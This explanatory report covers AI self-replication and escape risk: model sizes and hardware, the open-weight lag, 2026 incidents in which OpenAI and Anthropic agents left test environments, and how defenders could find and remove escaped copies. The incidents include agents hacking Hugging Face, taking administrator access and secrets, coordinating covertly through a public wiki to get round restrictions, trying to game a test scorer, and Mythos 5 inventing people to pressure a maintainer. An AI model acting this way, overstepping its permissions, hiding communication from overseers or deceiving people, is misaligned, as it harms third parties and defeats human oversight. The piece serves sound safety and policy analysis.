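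Other protections remain, but they depend on other people. Device makers can stop selling gadgets that anyone can log into, and Britain has banned weak default passwords on new ones. Internet providers may notice a TV box that suddenly sends or receives several gigabytes, although streaming video routinely causes downloads of that size. A replicator of this kind would also spread slowly, doubling its numbers only every few days by Zhou and Freeman's estimate.

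A frontier model with private weights faces nearly all the obstacles that a small model avoids. At the TV box experiment's ratio of parameters to boxes, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need almost 2,900 boxes for a single copy. It would also run far more slowly than 0.39 tokens per second, because many of its layers would be too big for one box and the boxes would have to exchange results constantly. In practice, it still needs a data center or something close to one.

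Large open-weight models fall in between. Nobody can keep their weights from leaving, but the hardware requirement still applies. Here are the three cases side by side, using Kimi K3 for the large open-weight model and the earlier worked example for the frontier model:

| | Small open-weight model | Large open-weight model | Escaped frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 26 billion | 2.8 trillion | 5 trillion |
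| Weights at half a byte each | 13 GB | 1.4 TB | 2.5 TB |
| Who has the weights | Anyone who wants them | Anyone who wants them | The developer, its hosts and the escaped copy |
| Hardware for one copy at normal speed | One gaming GPU | One or two AI servers | Two or more AI servers |
| Who could switch a copy off | The device's owner | The server's owner | The server's owner |
| Would its presence look wrong? | Only if somebody looked | No | Yes, if the host recognized the weights |

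A host that found Anthropic's or OpenAI's private weights on a stranger's account would know that something had gone badly wrong, but finding Kimi K3 there would not be suspicious, because running it is a normal business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that serves open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A rogue copy of a large open-weight model could rent the same machines for what looks like the same purpose, so its host would have to judge it by what it did, such as attacking other computers.

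### How far open-weight models lag

Developers eventually release open-weight models about as capable as the closed frontier models of some months earlier. This delay, called the open-weight lag, determines how long weight security can keep a given level of ability from becoming publicly available.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by counting the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, roughly level with the best closed models of early September. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

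Other general estimates are close to this. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) cites an average gap from Epoch AI of about four months. Mozilla also made its own estimate from METR's measurements of task length, which ask how long a job, in human working time, a model can finish half the time. The best closed models could manage jobs 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Since the closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months, that ratio translates into time as

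lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The open models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends simply continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months.

 That projection is shaky, though, because Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with every release cycle.

All of these figures depend on the tests used. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models from different years, because "Every benchmark is a product of a particular era." An old test may show no gap because every recent model does well on it.

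The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where a replicator most needs skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in this area, about twice Raschka's figure for the leading open model. The cybersecurity figure is probably the better guide for a worm or an escaped copy, since general benchmarks also cover things like scientific knowledge, which help very little with breaking into a server.

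If the cybersecurity lag held, an open-weight model with hacking skills like those that put OpenAI's Astra at the Critical threshold in September 2026 would appear around March or April 2027. That would leave only about six months to prepare for a model that nobody could recall once it was released. The date is a rough estimate, because an average lag across many tests may not apply to any one threshold, and a developer or government might decide to keep such a model private.

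These lags start when outsiders can first test a closed model. A company may have used a stronger model internally for months before then, which gives its own defenders some extra time.

### From a public file to a household device

A short lag between frontier and open-weight models doesn't by itself mean that a TV box can run a model with frontier ability, because the open-weight models that keep up with the frontier are enormous. Releasing Kimi K3's weights removed the need to steal them but did not reduce the model's size.

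Even GLM-5.2 is far too large for household devices. In an online discussion of an article called *GLM-5.2*, one commenter recommended a machine with four high-end workstation GPUs to run a heavily compressed version, and eight to run a less compressed one at a good speed. Another doubted that the heavily compressed version would have the same abilities. These comments are anonymous, but they suggest that an office or a wealthy hobbyist could run the model without a data center. Such machines are much rarer than TV boxes, but they are also much harder to count than hyperscalers' data centers.

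A given level of ability therefore becomes available in stages. Closed models reach it first, and large open-weight models follow within about 3 to 7 months. Models that fit on one gaming GPU come next, 6 to 12 months behind the frontier if Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds. Models that fit on a TV box come last, because it has a fraction of a gaming GPU's memory and speed, but nobody seems to have measured how much later they arrive.

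Concentrated hosting offers some protection until a model with a given ability fits on a gaming GPU, and much less afterward. Models with the abilities that GLM-5.2 showed in Zhou and Freeman's test may fit on one very soon. Models as capable as today's best closed models will take longer, and by then the best models will be newer ones that presumably still need servers.

Public weights also mean that a frontier model could cause lasting trouble without moving its own weights. It could start a small open-weight model spreading, much as GLM-5.2 did. The developer's upload limits would not prevent this, because it requires no 5 TB transfer. If the copies could operate without the frontier model's help, shutting it down afterward would not stop them.

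## Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In the planned replication tests, models copied themselves to machines that researchers supplied. During 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also reached machines whose owners weren't involved in any test. The agents ran commands on some, posted messages on others and took files. The developers' accounts don't describe any weights leaving, or any copy of a model running on outside hardware.

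### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to build a working attack on a specified software flaw. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal package service.

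Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among these 198.

On July 8, agents found a way to leave messages for each other on the package service, although OpenAI hadn't meant them to communicate. They also used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might have material about the test, and they got in with the help of login credentials that people had exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines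 in less than 13 hours.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload limits described earlier, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had got their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents could already produce passing answers, so they could apparently have cheated without attacking anyone.

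The investigators couldn't read most of the evidence themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigation didn't cover the quality of the company's security or anything the agents did after July 13.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the break-in three days later. At that point it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its network on July 19, and the next day the two companies found that they were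 looking at the same stolen credentials.

OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but on-call staff let the test continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the compromised package service offline and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

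Agents also got administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's responders had to shut down six workloads and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. In May 2026, METR had concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorized operations but couldn't make them highly robust.

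OpenAI's timeline of the intrusion does not mention a copy of either model leaving the company's machines. The company locked down the research model's weights by July 23 and stopped all use of the model two days later. OpenAI did not find and shut down another, little-used version from the same family until July 29, even though that version was on its own machines.

The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that no agents left OpenAI's network. This is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote the summary from press reports. The statement is also true only in the sense that the models stayed on OpenAI's servers. The commands they wrote ran on Hugging Face's servers, along with a small program that fetched further instructions.

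### The wiki and the sites found after it

Another group of OpenAI agents posted to an outside website without needing to break out of a sandbox. They were answering research questions under a time limit and had permission to read the web but not to write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) explains that in May they discovered they could edit DseWiki, a German programming site. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents first succeeded in editing it on May 24 and left around 18,000 posts there, by tbreak's count. By June they were pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages, they kept posting.

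Four independent researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) made the discovery public on September 4. On the same day, Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that many other wikis might be affected.

OpenAI may have known about the wiki for some time. According to CPO Magazine, the researchers claim that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site after the posting began. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't disclose the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026), but it did not say in its statement what it had known or when (Fortune, 2026). In the part of the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI calls the episode misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, says the AI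 community has no clear standard for reporting such behavior, and promises a framework.

Within hours of the first news report, volunteers began finding traces of the agents on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters reported at least 10 such sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Fortune (2026) soon reported 12. On simple text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about one task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times, which left someone's access key in a public log.

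Nobody has reported finding model weights on any of these sites, and most of the sites couldn't run a model. A wiki, for example, stores text for its visitors but doesn't let them run programs.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth. In all of them, Claude models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had misconfigured them, and the models could reach the real internet.

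In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Along the way, it tried and failed to find money for a phone number it needed to register an email address, but it managed to register without paying. This is one of the few observations of a frontier model facing a real sign-up check, and the check only delayed it. A cloud provider renting out eight servers would presumably require more, including payment.

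Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other companies' systems and stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic thinks its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dates from January 2026, but staff found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In each run, one Claude instance worked alone, and Anthropic found no sign that it had goals beyond the exercise.

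In a very similar case, the security company Irregular was running capture-the-flag tests for OpenAI, and a misconfiguration again gave the model internet access. The model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's name. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on August 4 (OpenAI, 2026).

### The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

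The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find their way through a simulated network and retrieve protected data. In 10 runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents also acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

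In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several incidents came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on somebody being alert.

Strictly speaking, no agent left its test environment here. AISI says this wasn't a sandbox escape and that no agent attacked AISI's systems. The agents went beyond what AISI had authorized, but AISI hadn't told them how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

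On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI describes messages, files and code going out, but no model weights.

### Failed boundaries or lax security

Some researchers conclude from these cases that boundaries around capable agents fail in practice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a post giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last such warning.

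Others attribute the incidents to ordinary carelessness. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax". He said the agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face hack negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

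Much of the published evidence supports Misra and Guerrero-Saade. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to the package service and let the test continue after the June alert. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their environment. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The agents' motives also look mundane. Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or crash their own run, because the results would help the others, and an agent trying to keep itself running would be unlikely to do that.

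Poor security was only part of the cause. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in commercial software, and they got deep into Hugging Face's systems, whose defenses OpenAI didn't design. They also disregarded ExploitGym's instruction to use only the intended flaw, and METR found that they recognized the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway. In Anthropic's case, Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make this less plausible, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unmistakable.

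So an agent that isn't trying to escape can still cause a serious intrusion while pursuing its assigned task, if it is persistent enough and the barriers have gaps.

### Outside machines and independent hardware

Agents have used outside hosts through other people's accounts. In late May, an OpenAI agent used someone's exposed credentials to set up a small web program on Hugging Face's hosting service. In July, another took over a container (an isolated software environment) that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and agents relayed their traffic through it. Modal's platform wasn't compromised. As with any stolen account, the provider's records would have shown only the real customer.

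These were small programs, however, and they depended on models running elsewhere. Early on July 12, a large number of the OpenAI agents' runs ended at once, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, though the agents were also finding little of use there. One of the larger files the agents took was 731 MB, and a 5 TB set of weights is nearly 7,000 times that size.

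Information left behind by agents did outlast individual runs. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. A group of agents can therefore keep making progress even though each run ends, but only while a developer or tester keeps starting new runs.

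The time it took to discover these incidents is less reassuring:

| Incident | Longest time before discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 3 days | AISI's security monitoring |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 12 days from agents getting online to OpenAI making the connection | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| DseWiki | 103 days from the first edit to publication, unless OpenAI knew earlier | Independent researchers |
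| Anthropic's fourth case | About 7 months | Anthropic's search of old transcripts |

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries largely through alerts and transcripts from their own systems. A copy of a model running on independent hardware would leave its developer no transcripts to search, so the host would have to notice it, as Hugging Face did.

No agent took its weights in these incidents, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were already supplying all the computing the agents needed, and taking the weights wouldn't have helped them pass a test. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether these models could have got their weights out if they had tried. They also provide no evidence that a model can keep itself running on hardware its developer doesn't control. Such evidence could be a host finding a private model's weights on its machines, or an agent that went on working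 after its developer had stopped serving the model.

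## Finding and shutting down copies after an escape

After OpenAI stopped using the research model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, the company took four more days to find a little-used related model on its own machines. Copies on other people's machines would presumably take longer to find. Whether defenders could remove every copy depends mostly on how many separate hosts the copies are on and how fast new ones appear.

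### What redundancy changes

Suppose defenders find each copy with the same probability *p*, and finding one copy makes no difference to finding the next. The chance of finding all *n* copies is

pⁿ

If defenders have a 95% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they find all of 10 copies about 60% of the time and all of 50 only about 8% of the time. On average they miss two or three of the 50. To have a 95% chance of finding all 50, they would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

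If a second search also finds 95% of the remaining copies, the chance of having found all 50 rises sharply, to 88%. But a copy may have survived the first search for a reason that still applies, such as a host that keeps no records, and the survivors may have made more copies in the meantime.

The assumption of independence can fail in the defenders' favor. A provider that recognizes one copy can search all its machines for the same file and remove every match. Suppose 50 copies are spread over several hosts, and each host has a 95% chance of finding all the copies on its machines and a 5% chance of finding none:

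| Where the 50 copies are | Chance of finding all of them |
|---|---|
| 50 hosts with one copy each | 8% |
| 5 hosts with 10 copies each | 77% |
| 1 host with all 50 | 95% |

The number of independent hosts matters more than the number of copies when finding and shutting down escaped copies. This is one of the better arguments for concentrated hosting, although a single host that misses one copy may well miss all the others it is running.

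The chances of removing each copy can also be linked in a way that helps the copies survive. If one host has 10 of the 50 copies and its government refuses to act, the chance of removing all 50 is zero, however well providers elsewhere search and cooperate.

### Removal as a race

Defenders who miss a few copies can keep searching, but they make progress only if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Suppose copies double every three days when nobody removes any, in line with the estimate for small models that Nolan reports. Each copy then produces on average

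ln 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.23 new copies per day

For the total to fall, defenders have to remove more than 23% of the copies per day, measured continuously. The average copy then lasts less than

3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 4.3 days

Winning by a small margin takes a very long time:

| Average life of a copy | What happens to the total | Time for 1,000 copies to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days | Never |
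| 4 days | Halves every 37 days | About a year |
| 2 days | Halves every 2.6 days | 26 days |
| 1 day | Halves every 0.9 days | 9 days |

Palisade's researchers cite a median of 10 days for companies to discover an intrusion. If detection took that long, the copies would keep multiplying. Defenders who already knew what to look for would probably be much faster, but they would have to be fast almost everywhere.

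A short average removal time across most hosts can hide a few where copies survive. If 10% of new copies land on machines where nobody ever removes them, those copies alone would double every 30 days, even if defenders removed all the others instantly.

### Why server-class copies would run short of hardware

The three-day figure is an assumption based on household devices. Nobody has measured how fast copies of a frontier model would multiply, and each copy would have to find several connected servers before it could run. Even if the copies doubled every three days at first, they couldn't keep up that rate for long.

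Ten doublings would turn one copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model into 1,024 copies, which would need about 65,500 H100s. Renting them at October's price of $2.74 an hour per GPU would cost $4.3 million a day. The last doubling alone would require as much new hardware as all the earlier ones combined, and ordinary customers already struggle to rent a cluster.

The earlier estimate of hardware outside the five largest owners gives a rough ceiling. If a thousandth of it were available to escaped copies at the end of 2026, it would hold about 235 of them. Copies that doubled every three days would reach that number in about 24 days. A standard way to model growth that runs out of room is

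new copies per day = 0.23 × copies × (1 − copies ÷ room)

When copies have filled half the computing capacity available to them, each one produces new copies at half the original rate. To stop further growth, defenders then only need to keep the average copy's life below 8.7 days instead of 4.3. If the average copy lasted six days, the total would level off at about 65, so defenders would have contained the copies without eliminating them.

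Small models can run on far more machines. A network the size of Kimwolf, the botnet of TV boxes and routers, could hold about 133,000 copies of the model that Anthropic's researchers ran across 15 boxes. If the number of copies doubled every three days, a single copy would fill the network in about 51 days, and the shortage of server hardware would not slow its spread.

### What a cloud provider can do

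Once a cloud provider knows which account to act on, it can suspend the account, disconnect its machines and keep the disks for investigators. This can take minutes, so most of the response time would be spent noticing that something is wrong, as it was in the July incidents.

A provider that finds an escaped copy and immediately deletes everything could destroy the best evidence about the other copies, because the disks and logs may record where else the copy sent its weights. But waiting gives the copy more time to spread. If the copies are in regular contact, shutting down one may also warn the rest, so providers have good reason to act together.

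Providers would need developers' help, because a provider may not recognize a private model's weights until the developer gives it something to compare them with, such as the forensic watermark described earlier. The developer might hesitate to admit that its weights had escaped, and the provider might hesitate to search its customers' machines based only on another company's claim. No American law seems to require a provider to look for an escaped model. Developers and providers could agree beforehand on who may ask for a search and who pays if the provider shuts down the wrong customer.

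### Payments, courts and police

Customer records give investigators a payment method and a name, though the name may be false. The card or cryptocurrency wallet that paid for one account can lead them to others it paid for. Tracing payments works against careful criminals at least some of the time. In 2021 the FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to a ransomware gang about a month earlier.

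A month is much too slow to stop copies that double every three days. Payment tracing would be more useful for finding the last few copies, or the people helping them, once providers had stopped the growth. It couldn't trace a copy that runs on a hijacked machine and never pays for computing.

Courts can authorize more direct action. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, spyware used by Chinese state hackers, from about 4,200 American computers. French police and a French security company had found a way to send PlugX a command to delete itself. The American part of the operation took about four months, from the first of nine warrants in August 2024 until the last expired in early January. The warrants covered only computers in the United States, and an escaped model presumably wouldn't include a command for deleting itself.

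Police usually have to ask another government for help to act across borders. In 2014 the Council of Europe found that answers to formal requests for electronic evidence typically took 6 to 24 months. The Council's cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, has a network of police contacts available at all hours who can ask for data to be kept while the formal request goes through, but neither China nor Russia has joined. Governments could move much faster in an emergency, and both the United States and China have reasons to want a rogue model stopped, but neither seems to have published a procedure for asking the other to shut one down.

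A government may also want to know who is responsible before it helps. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as key to shaping the international response. A model acting alone, a criminal's tool and a foreign state's weapon could look the same for the first few days, but each calls for a different response.

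### Checking where chips are

Police and providers need to know where suitable hardware is, and the US government has lost track of some of it. Chip location verification checks that an exported chip is still where its owner said it would be. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law review note, sorts the techniques by whether they rely on the hardware's own report of its position, its place in the network, or the travel time of its signals.

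The delay-based method rests on simple physics. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, and signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so for a connection over fiber

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 100 kilometers from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

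Engineers disagree more about whether location checks would work reliably for millions of chips than about whether they work at all. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated them on H100s. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls them unreliable and ineffective at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to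 requests for comment.

Nvidia has since adopted a version of the idea. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are in authorized places, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Even if they were all Blackwell chips, 100,000 GPUs would have only slightly over 1% of the computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts.

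No American law required location checks as of early December 2026, but the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require them on exported chips. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. A House committee's version from March 2026 allows up to a year and lets the department choose among verification methods, including on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced, so an owner could move chips back before the auditors arrived. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law in some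 form.

The Chip Security Act would help only indirectly against an escaped model, mainly by reducing the number of chips in places where nobody knows whom to call to shut a copy down. The act concerns exported chips, while most AI hardware is in the United States. A copy that rents a server doesn't move any chips, so every location check would come back normal. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't tell anyone what it is running. Nor would the act give the government an off switch. A supporters' fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes the text as ruling out any requirement for mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

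### What happened to large botnets

Internet providers can also cut connections between machines by blocking known addresses, and they can warn customers whose devices behave oddly. Defenders often use sinkholing, which redirects traffic from infected machines to a server the defenders control. This stops the machines from getting instructions from their operators and gives the defenders a list of infected addresses. Nobody has tried these methods against escaped models, but defenders have used them against botnets for years.

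The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected machine generated a new list of 250 domain names every day and checked them for instructions. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organizations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group and began to register or block the names before the worm's makers could use them. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help block those too.

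This contained the botnet well. The operators largely lost control of it and eventually abandoned it, but the worm stayed on the machines. In 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million still infected after six years of sinkholing. National cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference, and cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers.

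Mirai began spreading in 2016 through cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords. It doubled about every 75 minutes at first and reached about 600,000 devices. By the formula above, defenders would have had to clean the average device in less than two hours to stop that early growth. Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but Mirai could reinfect it within minutes if the password stayed the same. In December 2017, three men pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. By then one of them had published its code, and other criminals were running their own versions, whose descendants are still spreading.

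BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of cheap Android TV boxes and other gadgets, shows how hard cleanup is when malware arrives with the device. Some of the devices were infected before they were sold, and others picked up the malware from apps during setup. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency blocked about 30,000 devices infected with an earlier version from contacting the operators' servers. In March 2025, the security company HUMAN announced that the new version had infected more than a million devices, and that HUMAN, Google and other partners had disrupted part of the network. That July, Google sued the operators and put the number at more than 10 million, though some of the increase may be due to better counting. The FBI advised people to consider disconnecting suspicious devices. This works, but millions of owners have to do it individually.

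A botnet may return even after police take over its servers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a large botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. They then sent the infected machines a program that removed Emotet, but the botnet was back by November.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Defenders should find a frontier model much easier to remove than Conficker. Conficker was a tiny program that used almost none of an old computer's capacity, so the computer's owner had little reason to notice or care. A copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model takes up whole servers that other customers would pay to rent. Those servers have at most thousands of owners, all with professional staff, whereas Conficker and BADBOX 2.0 reached millions of households. A small model running on TV boxes would be much more like these botnets.

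An escaped model could be worse than Conficker in two other ways. Conficker's surviving infections were mostly harmless because they were waiting for instructions that never came. A running copy of a capable model needs no outside instructions, so cutting it off from any operators it has wouldn't make it harmless, and arresting them might not help either.

The model may also adapt to removal. Conficker's makers responded to defenders too, but they needed weeks to write each new version, and every infected machine then behaved in the same predictable way. Each copy of a model could react separately, much as the worm built by Guan and colleagues adapted to each machine, though nobody was defending those machines. The four-day and ten-day lifetimes in the table assume a constant removal rate. If the easily found copies are removed first and the others learn from their loss faster than the defenders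 adapt, removal would slow down when the defenders thought few copies were left.

### RAND's last resorts

If ordinary takedowns failed and the model threatened lives on a huge scale, governments might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three. It assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers only measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

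The most extreme way to shut down escaped copies is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the effect would be very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, and large data centers may be especially well shielded. The attack could therefore leave the machines a frontier model needs running while crippling the power grids and communications that people need to fight the model. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

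Shutting down the internet would slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this: interfering with the systems that route traffic, interfering with those that translate domain names, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points. The internet's redundancy limits all three. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers of the domain name system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, but if the servers were shut down, stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day. A capable AI might not need domain names. The internet also has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes.

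Shutting down the internet to stop escaped copies would cause enormous collateral damage, since finance, public safety, traffic control, industrial systems and the military all depend on it. It also wouldn't delete any copies, so people would still have to find and delete every one, and organize the search without the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though they remain speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing power a rogue AI needs. Another, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find copies and delete them. A tool independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control, but tight restrictions might keep it from winning. Vermeer points out, though, that the hunter could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find computing power on scattered devices. Concentrated hosting would then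 help the defenders even if it had failed to prevent the escape.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center or isolating part of a network. He thinks these would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where defenders can identify specific targets. They are also best suited to a model that needs several large servers, provided defenders can find the right building.

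## Published estimates of how long replication would take

Governments that want to prepare for an escape need some idea of how much time they have, and the published estimates seem to disagree. METR thought in May 2026 that agents inside AI companies could already start small rogue deployments, Anthropic's researchers expect small models to be ready around the end of the year, and Anthropic's chief executive worries about 2027. But forecasters tend to run three questions together:

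- When will a model first be able to replicate outside anyone's control?
- Once one copy is out, how long will it take to become redundant, with enough copies on separate hosts that removing some doesn't end the whole?
- How long after an escape could people still remove every running copy?

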